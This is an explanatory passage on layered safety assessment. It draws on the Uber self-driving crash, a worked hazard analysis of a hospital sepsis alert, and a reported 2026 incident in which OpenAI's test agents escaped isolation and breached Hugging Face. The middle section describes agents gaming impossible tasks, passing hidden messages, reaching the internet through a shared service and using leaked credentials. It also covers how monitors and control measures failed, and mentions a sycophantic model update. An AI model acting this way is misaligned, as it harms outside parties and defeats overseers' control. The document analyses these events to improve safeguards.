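| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
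| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, pushing a bicycle. The software did not recognize this because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. If it had kept classifying her as a vehicle, even though that was wrong, it would at least have kept a record of her moving sideways. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

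At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the danger, or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

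By then, even the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could not have prevented the collision. Uber had designed the software to brake that hard only if doing so would avoid a crash, not to make one less severe. When the one-second delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

### The safeguards around Uber's software

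The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency brake that could react to pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two companies told investigators that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These are real engineering problems, and they show that a second system isn't automatically independent of the first. But the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

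Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its automatic brake would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact and, in 17 of them, slowed the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than ten miles an hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which the system could help a pedestrian. Even so, a much simpler system could probably have done better than Uber's.

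The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, including from six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

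The investigators treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. People watch a model less carefully the more reliable it seems, so a human operator is not an independent safeguard. If engineers make a model fail a tenth as often, its operator may miss a larger share of the remaining failures.

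Uber had made this worse by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB criticised the company for having no adequate way to assess risks and too few people with a background in safety management. It also criticised Arizona for having no process for examining a company's safety plans before it tested cars on public roads.

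### What a test of perception would have found

Suppose Uber had tested only the part of its software that recognises objects. The testers could have found the changing classifications if they had thought to include a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road and had looked at sequences of images instead of single ones. They would not have found that each change erased the record of the pedestrian's earlier movements, because a separate part of the software predicted where objects would go. They would also have missed the one-second delay, the limit on braking, the disabled Volvo system, the distracted operator and the managers who rarely checked on her.

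Better recognition might still have saved the woman, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block if it continuously recognised her as one. A more accurate model could therefore have made up for several of the other faults, but those faults could be corrected without one. After the crash, Uber made the software remember an object's movements when its label changed and let it brake hard to make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's system on, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

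### Agents without an operating domain

Uber's software could at least start only on roads the company had mapped. Developers have no such map of the tasks users will give an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal. One user may ask it to repair a program, another to book a journey or search a company's files.

Engineers can still set some fixed limits, for example by cutting an agent off from the internet. Defining acceptable behaviour within those limits is much harder, because the same action, such as deleting a folder, may be what one user wants and a disaster for another. A second language model can judge each action in context, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

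Unlike a camera with a dirty lens, an agent can also search for a way around its guard. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can exchange messages, the others can then use the same gap immediately. The Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, which treats safeguards as slices whose holes rarely line up, is too optimistic when an agent is searching for a place where they do.

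### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The main source is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had turned off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

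No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. When agents got stuck, they tried to find the answers elsewhere. They left one another messages in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were ones no model had solved. The agents also used flaws in the service to reach the internet. They suspected Hugging Face might have the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems using passwords and keys that people had accidentally exposed online.

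OpenAI had received several warnings. Agents started leaving messages in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an automatic alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had broken down, they found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to pass messages and began to reach the internet again.

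Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

Several layers failed, for different reasons:

| Layer | What happened |
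|---|---|
| Training | It sometimes rewarded cheating and probing, which became more common |
| Product safeguards | OpenAI had switched some of them off for the test |
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got out through a service they were allowed to use |
| Monitoring | Alerts came on 27 June and 5 July, but none stopped the attack itself |
| Staff response | The test continued in June and restarted after two days in July |
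| Hugging Face's defences | They did not keep the agents out, but its staff caught and contained the attack |

Two of these failures came from a weakness in the shared service, which gave agents both a place to exchange messages and a way out. Training and isolation were not independent either. OpenAI reports that the agents that found the new way to pass messages in July had trained while the earlier gaps were open, and that training had rewarded agents for using unintended routes. The gaps in isolation had therefore probably helped to train the model to look for gaps. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates does not account for this effect.

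Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, while CyberScoop reports OpenAI's view that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' aims and conduct, as of security. It was a failure of both, because the models would not have tested the barriers if they had accepted defeat on an impossible task, and better barriers would have contained them even if they kept trying.

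Outside researchers have checked only part of this account. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and published 91 pages on it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June and the company's response to them.

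OpenAI argues that its newer safeguards would have worked. It says the program it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that in early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These claims are plausible, since the models wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the safeguards on an incident it already understood, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. A model that reasoned less openly would also be harder for the monitoring program to catch.

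### Why imperfect layers are still worth having

These failures are a poor argument for removing safeguards. A safeguard that shares a tenth of the model's failures still prevents about nine out of ten of them. Volvo's brake would probably have saved a life in Tempe, even though it was difficult to run alongside Uber's software. Hugging Face, which had no control over OpenAI's model and no part in its tests, caught the attack.

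The danger is that people weaken one safeguard because they expect another to compensate. The enthusiasts for mail-order software wanted to make each program less reliable because the others would make up for it. Uber removed the second operator after simplifying the remaining one's job. OpenAI switched off product safeguards on the assumption that isolation would be enough. Each choice was understandable, but a layer adds little protection if people weaken another because of it.

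OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson, writing that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It says it now puts separate barriers around each test and around the computers that run it, and is isolating or replacing shared services that could offer a way around those barriers. This should reduce the share of failures that get through every layer, though nobody can say by how much.

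Layers also reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, comparing two programs would have exposed at least 98% of either one's failures on average, though it could not show which program was wrong. OpenAI's layers gave three warnings before the breach, and after any of them staff could have prevented it by keeping the tests shut down until they understood what the agents were doing.

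OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The rule leaves less of the decision to tired staff at night, but its success will depend on the number of false alarms. If the monitors repeatedly stop harmless research, OpenAI will come under the same pressure that led Uber to delay its brakes.

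## A system-level assessment worked through on a hospital sepsis alert

Hundreds of American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but staff often can't be sure that someone has sepsis while it is developing. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its record-keeping software, is one of the most widely used of these programs. Several groups have measured its accuracy, but whether the alert helps patients also depends on who receives it and what they do next.

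### Alerts per 1,000 admissions

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model caught 843 of these (33%) and missed 1,709. It also raised an alert in 6,128 stays without sepsis. For every 1,000 admissions, this works out as follows, with rounding:

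| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, only 22 (12%) had sepsis. Picking 181 patients at random would have found about 12 of the 66 with sepsis, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

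Many of those 22 patients did not need the alert, because clinicians had already given them antibiotics on time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about five in every 1,000 admissions. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one the alert might have helped.

Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health agencies use, and excluded predictions made after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong,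 but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic also objected to the threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's statement that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many sepsis cases, and probably more.

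The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the same version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments and that 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### What the TREWS study compared

In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported on a different program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. They examined what happened to patients with sepsis after an alert, not only how often the alerts were right. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that those in the first group were nearly a fifth less likely to die in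 hospital.

This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may have been related to the patients' chances of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 1,000 have sepsis disguised by other illnesses, of whom 20% die. Clinicians respond quickly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the disguised ones, and a quick response has no effect on survival. The death rate would still be about a quarter lower after a quick response (13.3%) than after a slow one (17.5%).

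Statisticians call this confounding. Adams and colleagues could adjust for differences that appear in the record, but not for a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell, or for a ward so busy that all its patients receive worse care. Confounding could also make the study understate the benefit of speed, if staff hurry to the sickest patients. The study compared only patients whom TREWS had flagged, so it estimated the benefit of answering an alert quickly, not the benefit of installing the system.

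HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the tool has reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. If that figure comes from the 2022 study, it compares deaths after quick and slow responses, which is weaker evidence than a fall in deaths after hospitals adopted the tool. A randomised trial would avoid most of this difficulty. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran one in an emergency department to find out whether patients got antibiotics sooner when a sepsis warning went to both doctors and pharmacists.

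Suchi Saria, who led the Johns Hopkins work on TREWS, founded Bayesian Health, the company behind its commercial successor. In May, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its sepsis monitor, the first clearance for one that runs continuously. The company says such tools had previously operated outside FDA oversight. This type of clearance rests on a comparison with a device already on the market, so it does not prove that the monitor saves lives. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, had approved an extra payment for the monitor's use.

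### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. The original was a formula with one weight for each input. The new one adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. It beat the original everywhere, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the cases the model had a chance to predict:

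| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases with no usable score before onset | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of the cases at Emory but would have caught far fewer at Michigan.

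The last row concerns patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that first hour if the result is missing, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of cases. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of all cases. Some of the patients it didn't catch may have been so visibly ill that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital that expected it to catch 60% of all cases would be disappointed.

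*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and found that the model performed much better when evaluated by patient than by hourly prediction. The patient-level evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and the model's performance was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The hourly evaluation tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, and performance fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

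The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Counting by patient makes the model look better, because patients without sepsis usually stay only a few hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. But these hospitals had not tuned the model, and the study is a preprint. Tuttle and colleagues cite another evaluation in which a tuned version scored 0.84 on a similar hourly measure.

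Many hospitals limit the number of alerts by silencing a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When the researchers simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the score fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that if clinicians dismiss an early alert as false, the silence can block a later one that matters. The figure may exaggerate the harm, since a clinician who acted on the first alert would not need the second, but a test of the model alone would not reveal this danger.

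### A missing alert at 11 p.m.

A hospital can look for such dangers in advance with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson developed with John Thomas. An analyst decides what to protect, maps who controls what, asks how each action could become unsafe, and looks for the causes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch program meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies.

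The example below applies the same steps to an invented hospital that uses the second Epic model. Software shows the nurse an alert when a patient's score reaches 25, and then silences that patient's alerts for eight hours. One evening a 70-year-old man with a chest infection is on a general ward:

| Time | Score | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m. | 28 | The nurse sees an alert, examines him, finds only mild dehydration and dismisses it |
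| 11 p.m. | 40 | The software shows nothing, and a new nurse takes over |
| 1 a.m. | 46 | His organs begin to fail, and he now meets the definition of sepsis |
| 3 a.m. | 52 | The silence ends and an alert appears |
| 4 a.m. | 55 | A doctor examines him and orders antibiotics |

A study that counted patients would record him as a success because his score passed the threshold six hours before sepsis began, but the night nurse saw no warning until two hours after onset. If an alert had appeared at 11 p.m. and staff had taken the same hour to respond, he would have had antibiotics by midnight.

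### Intended use and boundary

The assessment begins by stating the alert's purpose, which is to warn nurses and doctors that an adult on a general ward may develop sepsis in the next few hours. The alert does not diagnose sepsis, and its absence is no evidence that a patient is well. The night nurse may not know this, and could easily take a screen with no alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

The boundary then separates what the hospital can change from what it can't. The hospital controls the threshold, the period of silence, staffing, training and how soon nurses enter their readings. It does not control how Epic designs the model, although it can tune the model, ask for information or stop using it. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the Dutch program, around data collection, model development and use in the hospital. They found that a boundary drawn tightly around a model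 is of limited use, because developers choose the model's data and design but have little control over what it learns.

If the analysts had assessed the system only up to the model's output, their assessment would not have covered the missing alert. The model gave the patient a score of 40 at 11 p.m., as it was supposed to.

### Losses and hazards

In STPA, a loss is an outcome that someone affected by the system wants to avoid. For the Dutch program, Rismani and colleagues listed the death or injury of babies, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of the patient's privacy. The adult ward has similar losses, plus needless antibiotics, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

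Three hazards, or conditions that can lead to these losses, matter most here:

1. A patient is developing sepsis, and nobody who could treat him knows.
2. Staff treat a patient for sepsis that he does not have.
3. Alerts take staff away from patients who need them more.

The ward was in the first condition between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. It would have been in that condition even if the patient had recovered without treatment, which is why analysts study hazards as well as deaths.

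*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes the next step, turning each hazard into a requirement. The first hazard becomes the requirement that if a patient's risk rises substantially, someone able to act must learn of it within 15 minutes. The second and third limit how far the hospital can go to meet the first. Sending an alert for every patient every 15 minutes would satisfy the first requirement but make the other two hazards much worse.

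### Who instructs and informs whom

Analysts next draw a diagram of the controllers, which can be people, organisations or programs, and of the information that comes back to them. For the ward, the main connections are these:

| Controller | What it directs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's sepsis committee | Sets the threshold and the period of silence | A monthly count of the alerts shown |
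| Alert software | Shows or silences alerts | New scores, and a click when a nurse dismisses an alert |
| Nurse | Examines the patient and calls a doctor | Symptoms, temperature, pulse, blood pressure |
| Doctor | Orders tests and treatment | Laboratory results and the nurse's report |

The right-hand column has two gaps. The committee sees how many alerts the software showed, but not how many it silenced. When a nurse dismisses an alert, the software doesn't record whether she thought the patient was healthy, had already called a doctor or was too busy to look. In all three cases, it silences alerts for eight hours.

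Rismani and colleagues add that a program's place in the diagram can change. If a hospital requires doctors to follow an alert, the program in effect controls the doctor, even if its official purpose is only to advise. The same can happen informally if nurses stop checking patients whose screens show no alert.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

The analysts then take each action in the diagram and ask how it could create a hazard. STPA gives them four possibilities. For the action "show the nurse an alert", the answers might be:

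| How the action becomes unsafe | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | The score rises to 40 and the software shows nothing |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | An alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics to a patient without sepsis |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An alert arrives after the doctor has already ordered treatment |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An alert disappears when somebody opens the record for another reason |

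The missing alert belongs in the first row. But silencing is also an action, so the analysts should ask the same four questions about it. Silencing is useful while the patient's condition stays the same, but unsafe if it continues after his condition has changed. The missing alert is therefore also a case of silencing that lasted too long. This description is more helpful because it helps the analysts see what to repair.

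They would do the same for the nurse's call to the doctor and the doctor's order for antibiotics. If the alert had appeared at 11 p.m. and the nurse had been unable to reach a doctor until 3 a.m., the patient would have been no better off.

### Causes

The last step of STPA is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The immediate cause of the missing alert was the eight-hour rule, which assumes that a patient whom a nurse has just checked will stay much the same until morning. Rismani and colleagues call this an incorrect process model, meaning a mistaken picture of the thing being controlled. The change of shift made the problem worse because the night nurse had never seen the earlier alert, which might have led the evening nurse to look in on the patient again.

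The committee silenced repeat alerts because nobody could answer them all properly. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues found that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model's false alarms thus contributed to a missed case even though its score for this patient was right. A more accurate model would have reduced the need to silence repeats, but the hospital could also have silenced them more safely.

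As in the accidents Leveson describes, every part had worked as its designers intended.

### When the model's internals matter

Knowing how the model calculates its score would not change this part of the assessment, because the rule would have hidden the alert whatever caused the score to rise.

Suppose instead that the score stays at 18 all night and jumps to 45 just after 4 a.m., when the doctor orders antibiotics. The record may have contained no sign of sepsis until then, in which case the hospital might need more frequent measurements. Or the model may have learned to treat an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. The hospital would then need a model that does not use the order, and shortening the silence would not help.

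The first Epic model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and Wong and colleagues think this may have contributed to its poor performance. It creates a loop in the control diagram. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the software alerts the doctor to possible sepsis. An analyst could have noticed this loop from a list of the model's inputs alone. Because the formula was so simple, its weights would have shown how much the loop mattered, but Epic kept the model secret.

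A hospital could still measure the effect without the weights by copying old records, deleting the antibiotic orders and scoring the copies. The second model, which has 66 features according to Tuttle and colleagues, is harder to examine this way. Engineers could change the features one at a time, but there are 2,145 possible pairs, and a dangerous pattern might involve three or more features.

The missing blood count falls between these two cases. Epic knew from its own tests that early scores without the result were unreliable. A hospital that did not know this might be reassured by a low score at 20 minutes. Its analysts could avoid this mistake without understanding why the scores are unreliable, as long as they knew that they were. The developer is in the best position to discover the problem.

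Knowing how the model works internally therefore matters most when the analysts look for causes and choose repairs, and has little effect on the list of losses or the map of the ward.

### Safeguards

The easiest fix is to end the silence early if the score rises by ten points or more. Under this rule, the night nurse would have seen an alert at 11 p.m., because the patient's score rose from 28 to 40. The rule doesn't require a new model, and any programmer can check it. It will also produce more alerts, which the hospital should count before switching the rule on.

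The software could also prompt a nurse who dismisses an alert to choose a reason, and remind ward staff to examine the patient again in two hours. The reminder should go to whoever is on duty, so that it isn't missed when the shift changes. Wong and colleagues suggest team meetings and checks by bedside nurses to separate true alerts from false ones. They note that silencing alerts reduces their number but can't make them more accurate.

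Finally, the ward needs a safeguard that does not depend on the score. Nurses could measure each patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure every four hours and call a doctor if any of them passes a fixed limit. But if the model and the fixed limits both use readings from the record, and nurses enter those readings two hours late, both checks will be late, which would be a common-cause failure. A bedside monitor that sends its readings directly to the ward's screens would help prevent this. A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill should also be able to call a doctor without waiting for the score or the readings.

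### Testing the alert and the staff together

The hospital can begin by running the system silently, as the hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study did, so that the model scores real patients but nobody sees the scores. Engineers then replay the records with the proposed rules to find when alerts would have appeared on a screen. For the patient in the example, the old rule would have produced alerts at 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., and the new rule would have added one at 11 p.m.

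Suppose the replay includes 300 patients with sepsis whose scores rose by ten points or more during a silence. If the new rule would have shown an alert for all of them, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate for such patients. This result covers only the software, not how people respond to the alerts.

To test how staff respond to the alert, the hospital could put fictional patients into a training copy of the record system and ask nurses to run a night shift with it. The exercise should include ordinary false alarms, a change of shift and a doctor who is busy elsewhere. It might show that nurses see the 11 p.m. alert but assume the day team has dealt with it. Staff who know they are in an exercise will probably be more alert than usual, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

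After that, the hospital could introduce the system ward by ward in random order and compare the time to treatment on wards with and without it. This avoids the main weakness of the TREWS comparison, because which patients have the alert depends on chance rather than a clinician's judgement. The hospital should also count needless antibiotics and delays to other patients.

A trial at one hospital probably could not show that the alert reduces deaths. If 10% of patients with sepsis die and the alert would reduce this to 9%, the trial would need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MetroHealth, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, had 1,850 usable cases in about a year, so it would need nearly 15 years to enroll enough patients. Several hospitals would have to run the trial together, or a single hospital would have to test only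 whether the alert leads to earlier treatment.

### Monitoring and the authority to withdraw

The tests apply only to the model, rules and staff at the time, all of which will change. Each month the hospital should record how many patients had alerts, how many alerts it silenced, how long staff took to respond and when treatment began. A sudden change in the number of alerts is a quick sign that something is different, though not necessarily wrong. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients changed abruptly.

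Accuracy is harder to monitor, because the alert can influence which patients count as cases. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a clinician to have ordered both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes). An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the alert look correct. If the model and the doctors all miss a case and nobody ever orders antibiotics, the patient does not count as having had sepsis, so the monthly report might not have included the man on the ward if he had died at 2 a.m.

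Doctors should therefore read a sample of records from patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly, including patients who had no alert. This is slow, but no other check described here could find a case everyone missed.

The hospital must also decide in advance who has the authority to switch the alert off and when they should do so. For example, the chief medical officer could switch it off after a month in which staff answer fewer than half of the alerts within an hour. The hospital must also decide how wards will look for sepsis while the alert is off. If the model version, the laboratory system or the rules change, the hospital should run the replay again before turning the alert back on.

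Withdrawing an alert is hard, and in practice impossible for a hospital that can't do without it for a month. More than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic model four years after the Michigan study. The 2026 study could not test both versions silently, as its researchers would have preferred, because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case sets out why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Its authors start with one main claim and divide it into smaller ones that together would establish it. For this ward, the main claim could be that the alert makes late treatment of sepsis less common without causing unacceptable harm to other patients. It might rest on five others:

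| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises before most cases of sepsis | Silent run at this hospital; the four-system study | Some patients have no reliable score in the first hour |
| When the score rises, a nurse sees an alert | Replay of past records with the new rule | Nurses may enter readings late |
| Staff respond in time, including at night | Simulated shifts; response times ward by ward | Staff may respond less as the alert becomes familiar |
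| Earlier treatment helps more patients than false alarms harm | The TREWS study; counts of needless antibiotics | Confounding, and a different product |
| The hospital would notice a decline and act | Monthly counts, reading of records, a named officer | Cases that everyone missed are hard to find |

Before the change to the silencing rule, the 11 p.m. alert would have disproved the second claim for this patient. A case with only the first claim, supported by a score of 0.82 to 0.92, would not have revealed the problem.

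The third claim is probably the weakest. At the four health systems, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Nurses will learn this from experience and may start to dismiss alerts without examining the patient. A trial lasting a few months can't show how they will respond after two years, so the hospital would have to keep measuring their responses.

Five reasonably good claims can also add up to a weak case. If the team is 90% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, it should be only 59% sure that all five are true. In the worst case, where at most one claim can be false at a time, that falls to 50%. The percentages would be judgements, but the calculation shows why a long list of evidence does not always make a strong argument.

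People who write an assurance case usually want to use the system, so they may look harder for support than for objections. The hospital could ask someone who did not work on the project to try to refute the case, starting with the third claim.

### Costs and limits

A thorough assessment takes a lot of time from people who are hard to find. Hong and colleagues write that STPA is labour-intensive and that many software developers lack the expertise for it. The depth of an analysis can also depend on who has time to talk. *From Silos to Systems* draws on eight months of monthly meetings with researchers for its analysis of an automated insulin pump, and on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for an image generator. Its analysis of the Dutch sepsis program relies mainly on one meeting and a published paper.

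Language models can do some of the assessment. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends walking trails. For under two dollars, GPT-4o suggested 20 groups of people with an interest in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. With human supervision, it then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis.

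But the low price covers only the suggestions. The researchers designed safeguards for just three of the 50 hazards and had to decide for themselves which ideas were practical. A hospital using a language model this way would still need a nurse to explain what happens at the 11 p.m. shift change.

STPA also does not estimate how often a hazard will occur. It can show that a serious rise in risk might go unnoticed during eight hours of silence, but not whether this affects one patient a year or one a week. The replay of past records provides that frequency. Without it, a hospital would have no good way to decide which dangers to fix first.

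No one can be sure that the list is complete, either. The four questions help analysts search each action systematically, but only if the action appears in their diagram. If nobody had included the silencing rule in the diagram, the analysis could have missed it and still looked thorough. Two teams could reach different lists, and Rismani and colleagues do not claim that their list of causes is exhaustive. Investigating real accidents and near misses is the best way to find what the first list left out.

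Hospitals do not need to do all this for every program. A short list of losses and a way to report mistakes could be enough for a program that suggests follow-up appointment times.

### What carries over to a general-purpose model

Stating the intended use is the hardest step to transfer to a general-purpose language model, because such a model has no fixed use. Rismani and colleagues had the same problem with the image generator. The boundary "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to the creation and publication of one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. They could then examine the prompts a user enters, the filters that screen prompts and images, and the decision to publish.

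A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can assess it almost as a hospital would assess a sepsis alert. The trail chatbot has a definite purpose, so its builders can list what might go wrong and require a check of current trail closures before it recommends a route. However, its users may still ask it about something else.

The developer of the underlying model can't do this for every product, but it can start from the losses it most wants to prevent, such as an attack on another company's computers or help with a biological weapon, and work backwards to the actions that could lead to them. It can also map who instructs and informs whom, and ask the same four questions. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff received alerts about their agents and let the tests continue or restart, much as the nurse dismissed the alert at 7 p.m. An analyst could have asked in advance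 what would happen if somebody dismissed such an alert and the agents' behaviour then worsened.

The search for causes should also include a type that Rismani and colleagues found and that traditional STPA does not usually consider. A model's abilities can change through retraining, updates or wider use while the safeguards stay the same. A sepsis model may therefore need a fresh assessment when Epic updates it, and a general-purpose model may need one when users find a new use for it, even if its weights have not changed.

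Tests of the combined system carry over only partly. The hospital could replay a year of records because next year's patients will mostly resemble last year's. A developer can replay old conversations, but they may contain few examples of what people will do with a more capable model. Simulated exercises are more useful to the developer because testers can set up a situation that has not yet occurred and watch how the model, the monitors and the staff respond together.

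A model that runs on its developer's computers is easier to monitor and withdraw in one respect, because the developer can see how people use it and can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days when it proved sycophantic. A developer that publishes the weights has to do most of the assessment before release.
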